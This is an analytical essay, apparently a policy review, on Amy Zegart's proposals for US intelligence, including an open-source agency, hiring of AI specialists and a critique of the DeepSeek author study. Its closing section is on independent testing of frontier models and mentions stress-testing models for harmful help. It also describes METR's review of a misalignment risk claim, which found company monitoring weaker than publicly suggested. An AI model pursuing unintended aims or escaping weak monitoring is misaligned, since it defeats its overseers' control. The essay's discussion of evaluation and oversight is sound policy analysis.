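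Her colleagues on a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accepted only half of this argument. *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021) reports that no commissioner thought the open-source centre belonged in the CIA. But they could not agree whether to make it independent, move it to the State Department, or put it under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, and they recommended a study. They also worried that open-source work might never thrive in a community that prefers classified data, even with an agency of its own. Chris Rasmussen, an officer at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, goes further and wants an open-source agency outside the intelligence community.

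In *Debating Open Source*, an article in the CIA's own journal, Favere (2024) draws on 15 years in the CIA's open-source organisation and its predecessor to criticise outside reformers. People there argued about how much to sort data before passing it on, and whether the work should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, media and history, questions that reformers rarely discuss. Zegart's emphasis on engineers suggests that she leans towards data analysis, though a good Persian linguist may notice a joke or a threat that software misses. Favere thinks half measures are unlikely to work and wants leaders to force a decision rather than keep the status quo.

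The proposed agency's distance from secret sources is another problem. Satellite images can show that China has built silos but not what its leaders intend to do with them. Zegart agrees, and says that spies, intercepted messages and cleared analysts will always be necessary, including to judge how secret and open findings fit together. She doesn't explain who would make that judgment if the open-source staff worked in another agency and another city. The CSIS task force sensibly proposed that cleared analysts suggest topics to the open-source staff and check the staff's main findings against classified ones.

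Her answer on privacy is less complete. Open sources include personal data that companies sell, and Americans and foreigners post on the same platforms. In the West Point interview, Zegart proposed starting with foreign data, because collecting Americans' posts raises constitutional questions. She said that more access would require more oversight, including rules on how the government collects and uses Americans' data. She did not say what the rules should be or who should provide the oversight. An agency that worked only with public and commercial data would need those rules before it opened.

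Unclassified work also carries security risks. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that the CIA and ODNI had confirmed a breach of an open-source intelligence system. A source cited in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. Even so, an adversary could learn what worries Washington from a list of what American analysts have been reading. The new agency would need strong security for its searches, even when the material is public.

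### Many applicants, few specialists

At the 2019 panel, Zegart and Morell disagreed about hiring. Zegart said that three top students she knew at Yale and Stanford, two experts in cybersecurity and one in nuclear issues, had wanted to join the intelligence community. She said none of them was going to join, because the start dates did not fit their graduation or the arrival of their clearances. Morell called the number and quality of the CIA's applicants "breathtaking". Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that the agency received 17,000 applications a month and hired between 1,500 and 2,500 people a year, or about one in a hundred applicants.

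Earlier in the same conversation, though, Morell had said he was not sure the agencies had people who could understand what China was doing with machine learning or quantum computing, although he said they had world-class physicists and missile engineers to study foreign weapons. He stressed that he had been out of government for six years. Ledgett replied that people outside the permanent staff did some of this work.

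These claims are compatible, because an agency can fill every entry class with excellent people and still lack the few dozen who could read a Chinese machine-learning paper and tell whether the method works. Delay also drives away specialists first. A history graduate who has always wanted to join the CIA may wait a year for a clearance, but a machine-learning researcher with another job offer that expires in two weeks probably won't. Three students are very little evidence, and Ledgett's totals do not show how many applicants had technical training. The agencies could measure the loss by counting how many technical candidates withdraw between the offer and the first day.

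The open-source agency would be especially useful here because Chinese researchers publish many of their papers and models, so a specialist could start judging them without a clearance. Zegart thinks moving people between government and industry is even harder than hiring them in the first place, for the reasons behind her fellowship proposal. Morell agreed that long service in intelligence leaves people out of date on technology.

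### Too little AI and too much

Hiring specialists will not help much if their colleagues ignore the tools they bring. In a Stanford HAI interview on 7 November 2023 (*Amy Zegart*, 2023), Zegart gave several reasons why adoption is harder than it looks. The 18 agencies all use bespoke technology, so somebody has to structure and label their data before one system can search all of it. Many analysts are uneasy about outside software that takes over tasks people used to do. Bureaucracies are also good at doing the same task the same way every time, which makes them fair and reliable but slow to change.

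Analysts' reluctance can be reasonable. The CSIS task force blamed culture above all, but it also found that analysts may face too many tools, often poorly suited to their work, and that the gains may be too small to justify the time it takes to learn the tools. It recommended training officers who handle contracting, budgets and security even before analysts, because those officers often decide what an agency can buy.

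Zegart also warned in 2023 about "too much AI". Analysts who rely on it may give too much weight to things that can be counted, when an army's morale, a regime's corruption or a leader's mood may matter more. She said AI also works best when the future resembles the past, but intelligence analysts often have to spot sudden change. The search for Osama bin Laden, which she discussed at West Point, illustrates the risk. Analysts had assumed he was hiding in a remote area with many guards and without his family. They had to abandon all these assumptions to find him, and a system trained on their earlier reports might have kept directing the search to the mountains.

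Part of the warning is out of date, because language models can now read soldiers' posts, court records and speeches in many languages, so evidence about morale or corruption no longer has to be numerical. AI agents can also gather such evidence for hours without help, and argue against an analyst's preferred explanation if asked. Sudden change is still hard for both people and machines to predict, because there are few past cases to learn from. A model is best tested by comparing its performance with that of the analysts it assists. The CSIS task force proposed doing this with "red cells" that would use AI and open sources to compete against ordinary analysts.

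A newer risk comes from how well the models write. An analyst can check a truck count against the picture, but a fluent page on Kim Jong-un's intentions is much harder to check, and a busy official may not try to check it.

Congress has begun to treat excessive reliance on AI as a practical problem. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require guidance on AI agents, labels on AI outputs used in lethal targeting, and a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or changed. The bill would also order research into how the agencies' use of AI could cause accidental escalation. Zegart had raised that fear in the West Point interview, after watching a Go-playing program make a move so strange that its human opponent left the room.

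The CIA's leadership is more worried about using too little AI than too much. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to be aggressive (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

### What Washington has done

By late 2026 the United States still had no separate open-source agency. The government has mostly tried to improve its existing teams. ODNI published an open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026, and the Army, the State Department and the satellite imagery agency have built their own programmes, as Favere describes.

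Some in Congress want to go further. The House Intelligence Committee gave open-source intelligence its own title in its version of the 2026 intelligence bill. Defense One (2025) reported letters of support from former officials and from companies such as Babel Street and Graphika, which sell open-source data or analysis and would gain from a bigger market. An amendment proposed in June 2026 would use an assessment of the agencies' open-source capabilities to guide their budgets (House Rules Committee, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the House committee's 2027 bill encourages shared services for collecting and distributing open-source material. That would reduce duplication without adding an agency.

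New central bodies now also face political opposition. The Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI* (2026) cites people close to the president who say he intends to all but eliminate the office. The Senate bill would abolish the intelligence community's innovation unit and its chief data officer. An administration that wants to dismantle ODNI seems unlikely to create a nineteenth agency, and even less likely to adopt the CSIS task force's option of putting open-source work under ODNI.

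AI itself has more support in Congress. The House bill would significantly increase spending on access to frontier models and create a chief AI officer to coordinate strategy across the agencies. The Senate bill would have the NSA open a research test bed to companies and universities, though for work on AI security rather than testing analysts' tools.

The Senate bill would create a fellowship, named after former senator Ben Sasse, that sends intelligence employees to technology companies and then returns them to their agencies. This reverses the direction of the Tech Fellows Program and avoids its clearance problem, because the fellows would already work in intelligence.

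## National AI talent and independent testing of AI models

An agency can hire only the experts that a country trains or attracts, and since 2024 Zegart has argued that this wider supply is in trouble too. She made the case in *The Crumbling Foundations of American Strength* (2024), a Foreign Affairs essay in which she argues that states once drew most of their power from things they could seize, tax or blockade, such as land, people and goods. Those still matter, but knowledge matters more than it used to, and a government cannot easily count it or stop it from leaving. *A Miscalculated Assessment of Power* (2024), a blogger's summary of the essay, gives the example that Washington cannot demand back an algorithm, or what a Chinese bioengineer learned as a postdoctoral researcher in the United States.

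According to CISAC's abstract, her November 2025 talk listed the resulting weaknesses, including falling school results, lower federal investment in basic research and outdated immigration policies. Her remedies are better schools, more public money for research, modern immigration rules and closer coordination between government, universities and industry. All of these are harder to carry out than her earlier proposals. Federal officials cannot order maths results to improve, for example, while a defense secretary could start a fellowship within a year.

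In a podcast interview with her colleague Elizabeth Economy for the Hoover Institution (2025), Zegart said that federal spending on research and development, as a share of the economy, had fallen to a third of its 1960s peak. She also said that China's spending was growing six times as fast as America's. Comparing with the 1960s makes the decline look steeper, because spending then included the race to the Moon. Still, Cobb (2026) reports in *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* that China overtook the United States in total research and development in 2024. Zegart worries most about basic research, which may take decades to produce benefits and which venture capital rarely funds. Google, for example, grew out of a federally funded university project on digital libraries.

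### Who built DeepSeek's models

Zegart studied DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. In January 2025, its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model, apparently at much lower cost, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. Zegart said on the podcast that R1 surprised investors and the CIA but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. She did not say how she knew what the CIA expected. If she is right, the agency missed work that DeepSeek had been publishing openly, and a few analysts who could read machine-learning papers might have caught it.

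Press reports described DeepSeek's researchers as young and untested. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the backgrounds of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. Zegart and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford, looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. It listed institutions for 201 of them, in some cases going back to 1989, and the pair used these to trace each career from country to country.

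Of the 201, 111 had held only Chinese affiliations, which Zegart called the most disconcerting finding. Another 49 had held an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for a single year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of those nine still had an affiliation there. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added two papers.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
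|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Five years or more in the US | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart write that most of their findings have "sharpened", but the figures are more mixed. The share of DeepSeek authors with only Chinese affiliations fell slightly, and the share with an American one rose from 24 to about 30 percent. Neither change means much, because the update used a stricter rule for including authors. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had only Chinese affiliations, so DeepSeek's core team looks more international than its staff as a whole.

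The evidence on experience is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares DeepSeek's most regular authors with everyone listed on an OpenAI paper. The 31 core DeepSeek authors had a median of 501 citations in 2025, against 338 for the 265 people on the OpenAI paper. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249. That median has since more than doubled, partly because other researchers have been citing DeepSeek's own papers, according to the update.

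### Mistaken identities

OpenAlex uses software to sort papers into author profiles, and it can merge people who share a name into one profile. The risk is higher for Chinese names, because many different names are spelled the same in Latin letters. One of the nine authors with long American careers appears in the study only as "B. Zhang".

The clearest warning sign is the profile under the name of DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang. Zegart and Johnston describe him as moving repeatedly between China and the United States. According to published biographies, Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and ran a hedge fund in China before he founded DeepSeek. His biographers would be unlikely to miss an American career, so the profile probably includes someone else's work.

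Other records look wrong too. The study lists DeepSeek authors as currently affiliated with Boston Children's Hospital and Health First, a hospital group in Florida. Past affiliations include Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Both names often appear in the small print of journal articles, and the software may have mistaken them for employers. Four authors apparently never studied or worked in China, although they contributed to a Chinese company's papers. Minghua Zhang, whom the study credits with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, shares a name with an atmospheric scientist who has long taught there.

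Zegart found the pattern odd, because she had expected the authors with American experience to cluster in the computer science departments of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. Instead, the 49 authors had links to 65 institutions in 26 states, including medical and bioengineering programmes. Economy suggested on the podcast that this reflected the founder's strategy of mixing disciplines, and Zegart replied that DeepSeek had copied American universities. A simpler explanation for at least some of the spread is that authors were mistaken for other people.

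These errors affect some findings more than others. A false match with somebody abroad removes an author from the all-Chinese group, so the true share of home-trained researchers could be higher than 55 percent. It could also be lower, because a catalogue of papers misses people who studied abroad without publishing. The claim that authors with American experience are the most accomplished is much less reliable, because a profile that combines two or three people tends to contain more countries and more citations. Zegart and Johnston could check the 31 core authors by hand against CVs and university pages, which would probably take a few days.

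The retention figures have a separate sampling problem. In the update, 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But all of them had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so Chinese researchers who trained in America and stayed there had little chance of entering the sample. A sample from an American laboratory would give the opposite impression. When Meta announced the staff of its "superintelligence lab" in June 2025, a leaked list described half of them as being from China. The update also found that how long researchers stayed in America did not predict whether they remained, but only 13 people had stayed for five years or more.

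A proper measure of retention would track foreigners who trained in the United States, wherever they went afterward. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) covers how many foreign doctoral graduates stay, and official figures on this come closer to such a measure.

The DeepSeek study is reasonable evidence that a Chinese company can build strong models with employees who mostly trained in China. But it covers only that company and does not measure AI expertise in American agencies.

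### Immigration and schools

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States should compete much harder to attract and keep foreign researchers, and should teach science and maths better in its own schools. The update separates two problems. American institutions train researchers who then leave, and China now trains many who never come to America. A better visa would do little to attract the second group unless they wanted to move.

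In July 2026 the White House considered similar facts but tended toward the opposite conclusion. In a report on American science, it called reliance on foreign students a national-security challenge, according to IANS's *Trump administration calls US reliance on foreign STEM students national security challenge* (2026). Temporary visa holders made up about half of the 2024 doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics who had confirmed plans. The White House said this reliance sidelined American students. Much like Zegart and Johnston, it also complained that the country trains extraordinary people at great expense and then loses them to foreign governments.

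The administration has been inconsistent on foreign talent. In August, a White House strategy promised to attract and retain top global talent in fields critical to national security, according to Graham (2026) in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*. The previous year's National Security Strategy had said that global talent undercuts American workers. In October, Trump announced $6 billion for science, including money for American students and early-career researchers. Custer (2026) argued in *You Can’t Build Golden Science Without Global Talent* that Trump's immigration policies could undermine the plan. The same month, Zegart's colleague Paola Sapienza warned in the Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* that the government was rewriting the rules for recruiting scientists and engineers while public attention was on the border.

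Zegart and Johnston's DeepSeek study contains some language that would suit people who want to keep Chinese students out, such as "one-way knowledge transfer" and the description of study abroad as a strategic national investment by China. Their data show where people worked, and they concede that it is difficult to infer intent from that. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* avoids the problem by treating the contest as a competition between research systems rather than a race for individual scientists. It argues that openness has been America's advantage, and that recent limits on access risk hurting the United States more than China. That position is closer to Zegart's recommendations than some of her own wording is, since a university can keep a student with military ties away from a sensitive project and still admit other Chinese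 students.

More immigration would also help companies and universities sooner than it would help the CIA. A machine-learning researcher who arrives from Shanghai generally has to become a citizen, which takes years, before she can hold a security clearance. She could work much earlier in an open-source intelligence agency like the one Zegart proposes, if its rules allowed foreigners.

Improving schools would take even longer. Zegart told Economy that the United States ranked 34th in the world in maths, and that its share of top performers was half of Canada's and a third of South Korea's. She called this a national security crisis and wants clear standards, regular measurement and more use of AI as a patient tutor. These changes may be worth making for their own sake, but a ten-year-old who gets better maths lessons now will not finish a doctorate until the 2040s, and nobody knows how much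 AI research people will still be doing by then.

In September 2026 Zegart and Johnston turned from DeepSeek to the American supply of scientists and engineers. The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* warns that the country's advantages over China are narrowing rapidly, and describes talent as one of the least systematically measured parts of the competition. It examines American talent more directly than the records of one Chinese company could, but it still covers the nation as a whole rather than the government.

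### Computing power for universities

Zegart also wants the government to provide computing power for universities. She notes that Princeton had to draw on its endowment to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips in the same year that Meta bought 350,000. She does not expect Princeton to match Meta, but she compares computing power to the highways of the 1950s, which the government built because the whole economy would use them. A bipartisan bill to provide it had support under both Trump and Biden but had stalled by the time she spoke in July 2025. Trump's October 2026 science plan promises investment in computing power, according to Custer.

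DeepSeek's R1 model somewhat weakens the case for a very large programme. Zegart said that R1 excited doctoral students because it showed they could do interesting research with fewer chips than they had thought, although the gap with the big companies remained large. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers could run, study and change it.

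To test AI models, universities need access to weights at least as much as they need chips, so public computing power solves only part of the problem. A university with enough chips can examine an open model without asking its maker, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide what outsiders may see of their closed models, however many chips those outsiders have.

### Who grades the homework

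In her 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Zegart objected that the few companies able to build frontier models were also the ones checking them for risks, and that these checks were voluntary. She compared this to students grading their own homework. She wanted HAI and other universities to have the means to examine and stress-test models before release. Stress-testing means trying to get a model to do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack, before a criminal tries it.

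Universities would be good at part of this job. Their researchers can publish embarrassing results, and they have specialists in medicine, law and biology as well as computing. But a university cannot delay a model's release, and companies can hire away its best testers. Some tests also require classified information, and only people with the right clearances can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons would help someone build one.

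Zegart told Economy in 2025 that she used to lean more towards pausing and protecting the technology, but that DeepSeek had convinced her this was misguided, because AI spreads no matter what its makers do. She now thought the United States should race ahead and set the standards, though she still considered the safety concerns about open models legitimate. Her new position makes testing before release more important, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied its weights.

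By October 2026 Zegart was discussing independent testing again, in a podcast with Colin Kahl. According to Morgan's (2026) summary, *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*, they discussed why frontier models need such testing, what that summer's OpenAI–Hugging Face hack revealed about concentrated corporate power, and the risk that private control of expertise leaves the country open to a technological Pearl Harbor.

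The companies now let outside organizations do some of the testing of their models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

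METR's work shows why inside access is valuable. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and that an outside academic would not have seen, led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

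Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for public regulators with legal powers, while METR's staff have no such powers and are there because Anthropic invited them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

The White House has meanwhile asked AI companies to hire outside auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. A company that hires its auditor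 can also replace one it finds too strict, as critics of financial auditing have long complained.

These arrangements are a clear improvement on 2023, and they partly address Zegart's complaint. They do much less for state AI capacity, which is the staff, computing power and testing ability that let public bodies judge and use AI without relying on its makers. The new experts work at nonprofits and audit firms, and the companies still decide who can test their models. If METR and Anthropic stopped working together, a congressional committee would have no testers of its own to replace METR.

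The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, is the obvious place to build public capacity to test AI models. One of its centres has already tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. In *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, recalls its earlier argument that NIST should become the country's hub for AI measurement and standards. Universities could then do much of the testing for NIST, using public computers. To include closed models, Congress would have to give NIST a legal right to examine them before release and enough money to hire people who could otherwise work for the companies.
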